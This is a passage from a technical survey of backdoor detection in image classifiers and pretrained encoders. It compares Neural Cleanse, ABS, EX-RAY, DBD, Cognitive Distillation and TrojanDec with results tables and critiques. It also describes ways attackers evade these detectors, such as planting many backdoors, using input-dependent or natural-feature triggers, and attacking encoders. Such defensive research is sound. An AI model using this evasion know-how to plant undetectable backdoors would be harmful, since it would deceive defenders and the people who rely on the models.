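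Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found a much lower limit on trigger size. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG19 network, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. They also question whether attackers need small triggers, because nobody sees the trigger until the attacker uses it, and by then it may no longer matter that it is conspicuous.

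An attacker can also defeat the outlier test by planting many backdoors. Suppose the masks of size 90, 95 and 97 in the ten-class example were also of size 20. The four classes with masks of that size would each have an index of 6.3, and the defender would still flag them. If the mask of size 98 were also of size 20, the median would drop to 60 and the median deviation would rise to 40. All five classes would then have an index of 0.67, which is too low to flag.

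Real mask sizes vary more than these, so the test fails with fewer backdoored classes. On GTSRB, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, each with its own trigger. The trigger search still recovered the right trigger for every backdoored class, and all of their masks were smaller than those of the clean classes. A person looking at the reconstructed triggers might notice backdoors that the outlier test misses.

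Several triggers for the same target class are less of a problem for Neural Cleanse. Wang and his co-authors planted nine triggers, each a white square in a different position. The first run of detection and repair removed only one, but after three runs each of the nine succeeded less than 5% of the time.

A one-to-one attack breaks the assumption that the trigger works on inputs from every class. If the trigger affects only stop signs, a search for a mask that converts all signs won't find it. The proposed remedy is to search separately for each pair of source and target classes, which succeeded in one test on MNIST but requires many more searches.

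Triggers that depend on the input are harder for this method, because it uses one mask and one pattern for all images. Liu and colleagues used Instagram filters as triggers. These filters change the colours of the whole image, and the change in each pixel depends on the original image, so no single patch can reproduce it. The same is true of WaNet's warps. For triggers of this kind, FeatureRE (2022) applies the mask to activations instead of pixels.

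### Clean classes that are easy to reach

Neural Cleanse fits a separate mask for each candidate target class. Each mask marks the supposed trigger rather than the content of that class. The samples come from the other classes, and the loss doesn't measure resemblance to genuine members of the candidate class. If a small piece of ordinary content can change the model's answer, the optimizer may return that content instead of a trigger.

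Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class. Depending on the random starting point, the search returned something like the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing 40% of the time. For the clean class "deer", it returned what looked like an antler. When the search finds the wing, the mask for "airplane" may be no smaller than the others, and the defender misses the backdoor. If the antler mask is small, it can cause a false alarm. NC-CSO, a 2025 modification of Neural Cleanse, addresses the confusion between triggers and natural features by also fitting a mask to the content of each class.

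Fewer clean samples make the confusion worse, because a pattern has to work on fewer images. For triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, the detection rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class.

In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) ran Neural Cleanse on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each of two datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest anomaly index in each group.

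| Dataset | Clean models | Backdoored models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTSRB | 0.73 to 23.30 | 11.64 to 71.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 2.56 | 22.98 to 244.94 |

At the recommended threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged every backdoored model but also many clean ones. Harikumar and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, of 0.68 on GTSRB and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Since no backdoors were missed, these scores imply that it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean GTSRB models and 4 of the 50 clean CIFAR-10 models. The index still partly separated backdoored from clean models on GTSRB, and on CIFAR-10 any threshold between 3 and 22 would have separated them perfectly. But a defender with a single model to check doesn't know which threshold to use.

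Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, report the opposite error on GTSRB, where Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors they had planted using white squares and Firefox logos of 6×6 to 14×14 pixels. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which Neural Cleanse detected white squares of up to 14×14 pixels on the same dataset, also in a network with six convolutional layers. Incorrect settings may explain part of the disagreement. The developers of the published code warn that they have seen several cases where such settings led to poor detection and repair. Low scores for Neural Cleanse in competitors' papers should therefore be treated with some caution. This sensitivity to settings is also a weakness of the method, since a defender with one suspicious model can't easily tell whether the settings are right.

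### Later searches for pixel triggers

Guo and colleagues kept the search for a mask and a pattern but added four penalties, after looking at the wrong triggers that the search returned for one clean and one backdoored model:

- The mask must not be too large, and the pattern should be close to zero outside it.
- Neighbouring mask values should be similar, which rules out scattered pixels.
- The model must still recognize the image when the defender blanks out the masked area, so the mask can't simply hide the main object.
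- The patch must produce the target class on its own, without the rest of the image.

The outlier test then uses a score that combines the trigger's size and scatter with three success rates, instead of size alone. Guo and his co-authors report that TABOR correctly detected whether a model had a backdoor in every setting, though it typically also flagged some clean classes in backdoored models. Their main comparison has 20 backdoored cases and only one clean case per dataset, so it provides little evidence about false alarms on clean models. The reconstructed triggers were often closer to the originals. For an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner on GTSRB, an overlap score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.58 to 0.97. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the score for the Firefox logo never exceeded 0.42.

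The third penalty assumes that triggers don't overlap the main object. Guo and his co-authors consider only simple shapes and symbols in the corners of the image, but an attacker could place a trigger elsewhere.

ABS starts from the network's neurons instead. The defender runs a clean image through the model and varies the activation of one neuron, holding the rest of its layer fixed, to look for a value at which one class's score jumps above the others. If the same class jumps for images of all the other classes, the defender suspects that the neuron is part of a backdoor. For each of the ten strongest candidates, the defender then searches for a pixel patch or simple image filter that activates the neuron while changing the rest of the layer as little as possible. If that patch or filter also moves other clean images into the suspected class, the defender concludes that the model has a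 backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models with one clean image per class. In every backdoored model, the best reconstructed trigger worked on at least 77% of the images. The rate was much lower in most clean models, but it reached 80% in a few clean CIFAR-10 models. The backdoored CIFAR-10 models had rates of at least 90%. The triggers from these few clean models again resembled antlers. So looking inside the network narrowed the search, but strong ordinary features could still be mistaken for triggers. The method also assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score, so an attacker might avoid detection by spreading the backdoor over several neurons.

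Other successors tried to reduce the computation needed to scan every class. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) borrows from the bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The scanner treats each class as a machine and spends most of its optimization steps on the classes that look most likely to be the backdoor's target. The paper reports strong results on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA.

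Harikumar and colleagues avoid the loop over classes altogether. A working trigger sends all images to the same class, so the model's outputs for different triggered images should be nearly identical. Their search looks for a patch that makes them so, without naming a target:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{j\ne k}\big\lVert f(x'_j)-f(x'_k)\big\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where $x'_j$ is the $j$-th clean image with the patch added. They then count how often the model predicts each class on the patched images and compute the entropy of these shares, which is 0 if all images go to one class. If a trigger works on at least 99% of images, the entropy can't exceed 0.135 with 43 classes or 0.113 with ten. The defender therefore gets a threshold from the assumed strength of the trigger, with no need to compare classes.

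The method separated all 50 clean models from all 50 backdoored ones on both datasets. It scanned ten GTSRB models in about 2 hours, while Neural Cleanse took more than 9. The search started from 50 random patches on each of ten models, and the resulting triggers usually fell into four to six groups. All of them worked about equally well, but only some resembled the attacker's trigger.

The approach still assumes a small trigger, because the defender sets a maximum patch size before the search. Without that limit, a patch could cover the whole image and make even a clean model give the same output for every image. The largest trigger Harikumar and her co-authors tested was 8×8 pixels, about 6% of the image.

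## Symmetric feature differencing, 2021 to 2022: masks for pairs of classes

Trigger inversion can return a working trigger even for a clean model, as ABS did with its antler-like patches. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) scanned a clean ImageNet model with ABS, which returned a patch for the class "jeans" with something like a pair of jeans in the middle. They call such a patch a natural trigger because it changes the model's answer through ordinary features of the classes. A 25×25-pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, made another clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

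A limit on trigger size doesn't solve this. In round 2 of the TrojAI competition, the planted patches covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit set at 3,200, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Some of these models had nearly identical classes, such as two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. A small patch resembling the symbol was enough to make the model classify one sign as the other.

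Liu and his co-authors therefore looked at which features a trigger uses rather than at its size. They called the method EX-RAY and published a revised version as *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022).

### Exchanging activations between two classes

Given a source class $V$ (called the "victim" class in the papers) and a candidate target class $T$, EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of activations that, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swaps the model's answers. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping their noses should swap the names that a face-recognition model assigns. Swapping both noses and mouths would also work, but the smallest set contains only the noses because the mouths aren't needed.

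The mask $M$ has one value for each channel of a chosen layer. A value of 1 replaces the whole channel with the other image's channel, and 0 leaves it alone. Write

$$a_{V\leftarrow T}=S_a(x_V)\odot(1-M)+S_a(x_T)\odot M$$

for the activations of a $V$ image after the exchange, and $a_{T\leftarrow V}$ for those of the $T$ image. The mask has to satisfy

$$S_b(a_{V\leftarrow T})=T\quad\text{and}\quad S_b(a_{T\leftarrow V})=V .$$

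A mask of all ones always works, since it exchanges everything. Like Neural Cleanse, EX-RAY lets the mask values vary between 0 and 1, and it minimizes

$$\sum_i M_i+w_1\,\ell\big(T,S_b(a_{V\leftarrow T})\big)+w_2\,\ell\big(V,S_b(a_{T\leftarrow V})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is again the cross-entropy loss. Each weight $w$ is large while its loss is above 0.1, which forces the optimizer to satisfy that condition first. Once the loss is lower, the weight drops and the optimizer concentrates on shrinking the mask. With $m$ images per class there are $m^2$ possible pairs, so EX-RAY matches the images at random and uses each one once.

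Trigger inversion supplies a patch $t$ that moves $V$ images into class $T$. The defender fits a second mask in the same way, this time between the $V$ images and the same images with the patch added. Call the two masks $M_{VT}$ and $M_t$. The trigger counts as natural if

$$\sum_i\min(M_{VT,i},M_{t,i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{VT,i},\ \sum_i M_{t,i}\Big),$$

with $\beta=0.8$, which means that the overlap exceeds 80% of the smaller mask.

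Optimization on a few images can return two masks that look different but have the same effect. EX-RAY therefore also tests each mask in the other's place. If the swapped masks still produce the intended answers more than 80% of the time, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies the model as backdoored if at least one inverted trigger fails both tests.

Liu and his co-authors were using class-specific activation masks four years before the 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, which fits one mask to each class. A mask for a pair of classes is narrower, because the features that separate a junco from a hummingbird may not be the ones that separate it from a dog.

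### An example with five activations

Suppose a model distinguishes blue octagons with a star ($V$) from blue octagons with an arrow ($T$). The "star" score is the third activation in the table below. The "arrow" score is 1 plus the fourth activation plus twice the fifth. All numbers are invented, and the masks contain only zeros and ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Activation responds to | $V$ | $T$ | $V$ + patch A | $V$ + patch B | $M_{VT}$ | $M_A$ | $M_B$ |
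| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| octagonal outline | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue face | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| star | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| arrow | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| purple polygon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Inversion has returned two patches. Patch A hides the star, and patch B is the attacker's purple polygon. Both make the model output "arrow", patch A by a score of 1 to 0 and patch B by 9 to 4.

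To swap $V$ and $T$, the mask needs both the star and the arrow. Exchanging only the arrow activation gives the star image scores of 4 for "star" and 6 for "arrow", as intended. But the arrow image scores 0 for "star" and 1 for "arrow", so the model still answers "arrow". Exchanging only the star activation gives the arrow image scores of 4 and 6, so the model still answers "arrow" for that image.

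For patch A, the overlap with $M_{VT}$ is 1 and the smaller mask has size 1. Since 1 is more than 0.8, the patch is natural. For patch B, the overlap is 0, so the defender reports a backdoor.

The example also shows why the exchange has to work in both directions. If the mask only had to turn stars into arrows, either activation alone would be enough, and the optimizer might pick the arrow. The mask for patch A would still contain only the star, so the overlap would be 0 and the defender would raise a false alarm. A patch can change the answer by suppressing features of $V$ as well as by adding features of $T$, and a one-way mask may find only one of these.

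Liu and colleagues tested one-way versions on the TrojAI models. In round 4, requiring only the exchange from $V$ to $T$ raised false alarms for patch triggers from 53 to 82, as this explanation predicts. In round 2, the same change left false alarms at 19 but reduced detected backdoors from 198 to 157, which the explanation doesn't account for. The symmetric version had the highest accuracy in all six TrojAI comparisons.

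### The TrojAI results

The TrojAI models classify synthetic traffic signs, and their triggers are either coloured polygons or Instagram filters. Liu and his co-authors ran ABS with a generous size limit, so that it would miss few backdoors, and used EX-RAY to discard natural triggers. Each cell in the table gives the result for ABS alone, then for ABS with EX-RAY. The last column gives the accuracy of calling every model clean, calculated from the numbers of models.

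| Round, trigger | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy (%) | All called clean (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0 → 88.3 | 66.7 |
| 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 62.6 → 87.4 | 66.7 |
| 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2 → 87.0 | 66.7 |
| 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 52.8 → 81.2 | 66.7 |
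| 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2 → 85.9 | 77.9 |
| 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53.1 → 80.9 | 58.3 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms. It also discarded 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had caught, which Liu and his co-authors describe as a small increase in missed backdoors. That description seems generous, since missed polygon backdoors rose from 22 to 78 in round 2. Much of this loss does not show up in accuracy because clean models outnumber backdoored ones in every row. The largest accuracy gain, almost 42 points in round 4, came partly because ABS alone had done much worse than calling every model clean.

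The competition's hidden test sets give better evidence. On these sets, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3, and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. After tuning on the public models, ABS with EX-RAY ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

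Measuring how close the triggered images' activations are to those of genuine $T$ images worked less well than EX-RAY. On round 2 polygons, this test detected 188 backdoors with 93 false alarms, while EX-RAY detected 198 with 19 false alarms. The distance includes every activation, including many that have little effect on the choice between the two classes.

Natural triggers are more common in some models than in others. From round 3 onwards, the TrojAI organizers added adversarial training, which trains a model on slightly altered images so that small changes affect it less. ABS then raised fewer false alarms at the same size limit. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a direct test on round 11 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report. They optimized patches against clean and backdoored models and found similar success rates in both, except where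 the search had rediscovered a planted trigger. Otherwise, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural weaknesses probably hadn't distorted the competition's scores.

The round 11 models had adversarial training of varying strength, so this doesn't contradict the many false alarms of round 2. In several rounds, but not all, Reese and colleagues found that the clean models most detectors wrongly flagged had received more adversarial training than other clean models. This is harder to reconcile with the reason for introducing adversarial training, though they don't claim that the training caused the false alarms.

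A natural trigger is a false alarm only if the goal is to detect tampering. An attacker could still use one, and it may be harder to remove than an injected one. Liu and his co-authors retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on correctly labeled images containing the inverted triggers. In the backdoored models, the average size of the inverted trigger rose from 19 to 97 pixels, and accuracy fell by 1.0 point. In the clean models, the average size rose from 26 to 60 pixels, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

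### Large and input-dependent triggers

Because EX-RAY doesn't require triggers to be small, a defender can search for large ones during inversion and then discard the natural ones. The 2022 paper tests this on attacks where size doesn't reliably distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. In a composite attack, the trigger is ordinary content from another class, such as a butterfly that makes the model classify a cat as a bird. Detection accuracy on these attacks was 83% to 88% with EX-RAY, depending on the dataset, and 58% to 70% with ABS alone. For triggers that imitate a reflection in a window, accuracy was 80% to 85% with EX-RAY and 55% to 68% with ABS alone.

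In a hidden-trigger attack, the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images of the target class so that the network's internal activations on them resemble its activations on triggered images. On 34 ImageNet models, half of them with such a backdoor, adding EX-RAY to ABS raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. ABS with EX-RAY detected 15 backdoors and flagged 3 clean models, while ABS alone detected 12 and flagged 6.

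The 2021 version reported a much larger gain for this attack, from 30% to 82% on 23 models. In that test, ABS had to use the same 4,000-pixel size limit as EX-RAY and flagged 16 of the 17 clean models. In 2022, ABS used the limit that worked best for it, so that comparison is fairer.

In the supplement to the 2022 paper, ABS with EX-RAY reached 82.5% accuracy on WaNet and 87.5% on the input-aware attack, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each. The counts printed for WaNet add up to 41 models, but 82.5% would fit classifying 15 of the 20 backdoored models and 18 of the 20 clean ones correctly. These results are encouraging because no fixed patch can reproduce a warp. Presumably the inverted patch only has to activate the backdoor through features that don't belong to the target class. The supplement gives no figures for ABS alone on these attacks, so the results don't show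 how much EX-RAY contributed.

### Dependence on the inverted trigger

EX-RAY's accuracy depends on the scanner that supplies its triggers. If inversion finds no trigger for a backdoored model, EX-RAY can't detect the backdoor, and if inversion returns a natural trigger instead of the planted one, EX-RAY will probably classify the model as clean. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner on round 2 polygons, EX-RAY cut false alarms from 332 to 73, but also cut correct detections from 180 to 127.

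The defender also needs clean images of both classes in the pair, which in practice means every class, because the source and target classes are unknown beforehand. Liu and his co-authors usually had about ten images per class, but only two to five in round 4. Only pairs with an inverted trigger need masks, which reduces the computation. ABS returned 8.5 triggers per model on average, and EX-RAY added 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds that ABS took.

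Liu and colleagues examined two of EX-RAY's mistakes. In one clean model, the two signs were so similar that an almost arbitrary disturbance turned one into the other. The disturbance had little to do with the features that separated the classes, so EX-RAY reported a backdoor. In a backdoored model, the source and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. The masks therefore overlapped, and EX-RAY classified the model as clean.

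An attacker could create that second situation on purpose. Liu and his co-authors cut patches out of dog pictures and used them as triggers for the class "dog" in CIFAR-10 models. EX-RAY detected every backdoor with patches of 80 or 120 pixels, 80% of those with 160 pixels, and half of those with 200 pixels, which is about a fifth of the image. Liu and his co-authors argue that the largest patch is hardly a meaningful attack because it also made clean models classify images as "dog" 70% of the time. But the attacker still gains the remaining 30%, and a detector that looks for features foreign to the target class has little to find.

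## Defences that judge single samples, from Huang et al. 2022 to 2026

EX-RAY and Neural Cleanse both judge whether a model has a backdoor. Defences that judge images one at a time, during training or after deployment, do not need to guess the target class or reconstruct a trigger.

### Training the two halves of the network separately

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, proposed a defence called DBD for people who train on images from an untrusted source. The defender controls the training but has no images known to be clean, whereas in post-training detection the defender has some clean images but does not control the training.

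DBD started from a comparison of two ways to train on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. After ordinary training, the activations of the poisoned images formed their own cluster, but after self-supervised training, which uses no labels, the poisoned images lay among images of their true class. The self-supervised method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, blurring and changing colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar activations. The alterations damage many triggers, and without labels the network has no target class to connect a trigger to.

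The defence has three stages:

1. Train the feature extractor with SimCLR on all the images, without labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and train the final classifier on all the images with the labels they came with. Then rank the images by their loss and treat the half with the lowest loss as credible.
3. Remove the labels from the other half and fine-tune the whole network on both halves. This is semi-supervised learning, in which the network also learns from its own guesses about the unlabelled images. Repeat the ranking after every pass through the data.

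For example, after the first stage, a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" has activations similar to those of other stop signs, nearly all of which have the label "stop". The final classifier can't easily fit the odd label, so the loss is high and the image probably loses its label in the third stage. The second stage uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for data with some wrong labels, because it separates poisoned from clean images more widely than ordinary cross-entropy. The ranking can contain errors as long as it keeps most poisoned images out of the credible half.

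Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 and on 30 classes from ImageNet, with 5% of the training images poisoned. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent. The Neural Cleanse column shows results for its unlearning repair, which also used a set of clean images.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | DBD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94.9 / 100 | 94.3 / 2.3 | 92.4 / 1.0 |
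| CIFAR-10, blended | 94.1 / 98.3 | 93.0 / 5.7 | 92.2 / 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.3 / 98.6 | 92.4 / 98.5 | 91.2 / 0.4 |
| ImageNet, patch | 80.2 / 90.5 | 80.7 / 32.2 | 81.0 / 0.3 |
| ImageNet, blended | 82.1 / 95.6 | 82.1 / 27.3 | 81.6 / 0.2 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 81.0 / 96.2 | 80.3 / 99.3 | 82.1 / 0.3 |

DBD also lowered the success of the label-consistent attack from 99% to below 1%, though clean accuracy fell by up to 5.2 points. Huang and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 2% for the attacks in the table, but their CIFAR-10 figures show losses of 2.5 points for the patch and 3.1 for WaNet. On ImageNet, they tested a weakened form of WaNet that left out the random extra warps Nguyen and Tran had added to avoid detection, because the attack succeeded only 32% of the time with those warps.

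The first stage accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. When Huang et al. replaced it with ordinary supervised training and kept the other stages, attack success stayed at 98% or higher for all four attacks on CIFAR-10. With the self-supervised extractor and a final classifier trained on all the labels, attack success was already between 5% and 7%, but clean accuracy was only about 82%. The third stage recovered most of the lost accuracy and removed most of the remaining backdoor.

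DBD therefore depends on self-supervised training being hard to poison. Huang and colleagues tried a trigger optimized to make poisoned images cluster together after self-supervised training, and it succeeded only 1.0% of the time. They excluded three published attacks on self-supervised learning because, they wrote, these attacks need control over more than the training data. A later paper on the detector TrojanDec describes two of the three as attacks that only poison the data. In its tests, one of the two succeeded 90% of the time against an undefended encoder. So the exclusion looks mistaken, and DBD may be weaker against an attacker who expects it.

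### Whether DBD learns a feature mask

Yang and colleagues list DBD among the methods with global feature masks. The three stages solve these problems, with $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the weights of the feature extractor and the final classifier:

$$\min_{w_a}\sum_{x}L_1(x;w_a),\qquad \min_{w_b}\sum_{(x,y)}L_2\big(f_{w_a,w_b}(x),y\big),\qquad \min_{w_a,w_b}L_3(D_{\text{credible}},D_{\text{unlabelled}};w_a,w_b).$$

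These defences solve only for the network's weights, and none of them uses a mask over pixels or activations. The closest thing to a mask is the choice of which images keep their labels, which selects samples rather than features.

Huang and colleagues themselves place DBD closest to "poison suppression", meaning defences that stop poisoned samples from taking effect during training. Xu and colleagues, who include four of the five people who wrote the DBD paper, put it in the same category. They also cite it for dividing a network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. That division is probably why DBD came to be grouped with feature masking, since later methods place their masks between the two parts. DBD's good results are not evidence for or against global masks.

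### The smallest part of an image that preserves the output

A method from the following year, by a different Huang, does fit a mask, and fits it to a single image. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, look for the smallest part of an image that leaves the model's output unchanged. They call this Cognitive Distillation. For one image $x$, it solves

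$$\min_{m}\ \lVert f(x)-f(x\odot m+(1-m)\odot\delta)\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m).$$

The mask $m$ has one value between 0 and 1 per pixel. The first term penalizes any change in the output, the second keeps the mask small, and the third (total variation) makes neighbouring values similar. $\delta$ is a random colour, redrawn at every optimization step, that fills the removed parts. An earlier version filled them with black, and the optimizer dropped the dark pixels of a trigger because they were already close to black and removing them barely changed the output. The output $f$ can be the class scores or the activations of the last convolutional layer.

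Neural Cleanse searches for a change that moves many images into a given class when added to them. Cognitive Distillation instead works on one image at a time, searching for what can be removed without changing the model's output. It needs no class label or candidate target class, because it uses the model's output on the full image as the reference. The mask marks the part of the image that is kept, which should be the main object in a clean image and the trigger in a triggered one. The method doesn't assume in advance which of the two the mask will mark.

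The test statistic is the mask's size, $\lVert m\rVert_1$. The defender flags an image if its mask is unusually small, for instance more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the average mask size for a set of clean images.

The definition doesn't guarantee that triggered images have small masks. In the four-activation example from the beginning, the stop sign with the sticker scores 5 for "stop" and 9 for "speed limit". Keeping only the sticker would change these scores to 0 and 8. To preserve both scores, the mask would have to keep the sign as well as the sticker, making it larger than the mask for a clean sign. The method works only if the trigger also suppresses the influence of everything else in the image.

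On backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the mask of a clean image was large and covered the main object. For patches and other local triggers, the mask showed the trigger. For eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, the masks consisted of scattered pixels with little relation to the object. Huang and colleagues then poisoned new training sets with only the part of each trigger inside the mask, about 40% of the image for these eight attacks. Models trained on these sets still responded to the full trigger about as often as before. The networks had apparently been using only part of the trigger, though 40% of an image is larger than the paper's descriptions of the masks suggest.

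The table gives the ROC-AUC, in percent, for telling poisoned from clean images for six attacks on the CIFAR-10 training set, averaged over the tested architectures. STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The frequency detector is a classifier trained to recognize traces of triggers in an image's frequency spectrum.

| Attack | Cognitive Distillation, class scores | Cognitive Distillation, activations | STRIP | Frequency detector |
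| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 94.0 | 88.9 | 97.9 | 92.3 |
| Blended | 93.5 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| Label-consistent | 98.8 | 93.5 | 97.3 | 98.9 |
| Input-aware | 98.0 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 97.8 |
| WaNet | 95.7 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 96.3 |
| Smooth | 91.1 | 82.1 | 58.5 | 51.3 |

Cognitive Distillation never fails badly, though it is not always the best. Each of the other methods does little better than guessing on at least one attack. The frequency detector scores only 51% on the smooth trigger because that trigger leaves few traces in the frequency spectrum. Over the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the version of Cognitive Distillation that uses class scores averages 95.5, compared with 84.6 for the frequency detector. Cognitive Distillation did slightly worse on test images than on training images, with the largest drop on the label-consistent attack, from 98.8 to 85.3.

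For the input-aware and WaNet rows, Huang and colleagues used the attacks' triggers but not the special training that helps these attacks evade detectors, because they assume an attacker who can only poison data. The results therefore provide little evidence about the attacks in their original form.

An ROC-AUC also does not show how many false alarms a particular threshold produces. In one setting, the paper places the threshold one standard deviation below the average mask size of clean images. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, this threshold would flag about 16% of clean images.

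Some of these false alarms would come from ordinary shortcuts. Huang and colleagues applied the method to classifiers for attributes such as gender, trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Among the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup were heavily overrepresented. They present this as a way to find bias in a dataset, and it may well be useful for that. In backdoor detection, however, such images could cause false alarms, because a small mask shows only that the model can classify the image from a few features, which need not be a backdoor trigger.

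The amount of computation grows with the number of images, not the number of classes. Each mask takes 100 optimization steps, so checking the whole CIFAR-10 training set amounts to about 100 passes through the data, compared with 60 for training the model.

### Encoders have no classes to fit a mask to

Many developers now start from an encoder, a feature extractor that someone else has trained on a large set of unlabelled images. They then collect a smaller labelled set and train only a final classifier on the encoder's activations. OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used encoder, on 400 million pairs of images and texts.

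Attackers can plant backdoors in encoders too. In the BadEncoder attack, the attacker fine-tunes an encoder so that any image with the trigger gets nearly the same activations as a reference image, such as a photograph of a truck. If someone later builds a classifier on that encoder and the classifier recognizes trucks, it will classify triggered images as trucks.

A class-dependent mask can't be fitted to such an encoder. To fit a mask for class $c$, the defender needs images labelled $c$ and a score for $c$ that the mask should preserve. In the earlier notation, the encoder is $S_a$ without $S_b$, so it returns activations but no scores, and its training data had no labels. The attacker's target is a point in the space of activations, which becomes a class only when somebody trains a classifier on top. The global mask of Xu and colleagues, which covers all classes at once, can't be fitted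 either, because its loss also needs $S_b$ and labels.

A developer who has added a classifier to the encoder does have classes and could test the combined model. Liu, Wang and Jia (2025), in *TrojanDec*, tried this with Neural Cleanse on a backdoored encoder and three ten-class datasets. The anomaly indices were 0.94, 1.18 and 0.70, all well below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor every time. They didn't test a class-dependent mask, and the Neural Cleanse results don't show how well one would work. Such a mask would need labelled clean images of each class, whereas the two methods below need only the encoder and the image being tested.

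### TrojanDec: one square moved across the image

Liu and colleagues slide a square of random pixels over the image. At each position, they measure how much the encoder's output changes by computing the cosine similarity between the activations of the masked copy and those of the original. By default, a 15×15 square moves one pixel at a time over a 32×32 image, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 masked copies.

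The similarities should fall into two groups if the image has a patch trigger, and form one group if the image is clean. In the example that Liu and colleagues plot, covering at least a quarter of the trigger usually brought the similarity below 0.7, because the backdoor no longer worked. Most other positions gave similarities above 0.9.

To choose between one group and two, TrojanDec uses the gap statistic. It splits the similarities into $K$ clusters, measures the spread $W_K$ within the clusters, and compares this with the spread $W^*_{K,b}$ in $B$ sets of uniform random numbers:

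$$G(K)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W^*_{K,b}-\log W_K .$$

A large $G(K)$ means that $K$ clusters fit the data much better than they fit random numbers. The image counts as clean if $G(1)\ge G(2)-s$, where $s$ allows for random variation between the $B$ sets. This test does not need clean images to set a threshold.

In TrojanDec, the defender tries every position of a fixed square mask rather than fitting the mask, so the method needs no gradients and works on an encoder that is available only through a web service.

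Against BadEncoder attacks on encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or STL10 (another set of small photographs), TrojanDec wrongly flagged 0.1% to 1.0% of clean images and missed at most 1.1% of triggered ones. On backdoored versions of CLIP and of an ImageNet encoder from Google, it wrongly flagged as many as 4.2% of clean images on one dataset and missed at most 1.2% of triggered ones. Triggers at random positions raised the miss rate to as much as 3.1%, and a 16×16 trigger, slightly larger than the square, raised it to 4.4%.

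When TrojanDec flags an image, it takes the masked copy least similar to the original, in which the square probably covers the trigger. It then fills in the square with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. On STL10 this lowered attack success from 100% to 1.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 points.

All this assumes that the trigger is a patch. A blended trigger is spread across the whole image, so the default square, which covers 22% of the image, would leave most of the trigger visible wherever it was placed, and the similarities might never split into two groups. Liu and colleagues adapted the blended attack to encoders but set it aside, writing that its success rate was low on STL10 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. But their figures are 69% for STL10 and 100% for EuroSAT, with 0% for a third dataset. They report no detection test for the attack, though it deserved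 one because it worked every time on one of the three datasets. They name triggers other than patches as future work.

### BackdoorIDS: covering the image bit by bit

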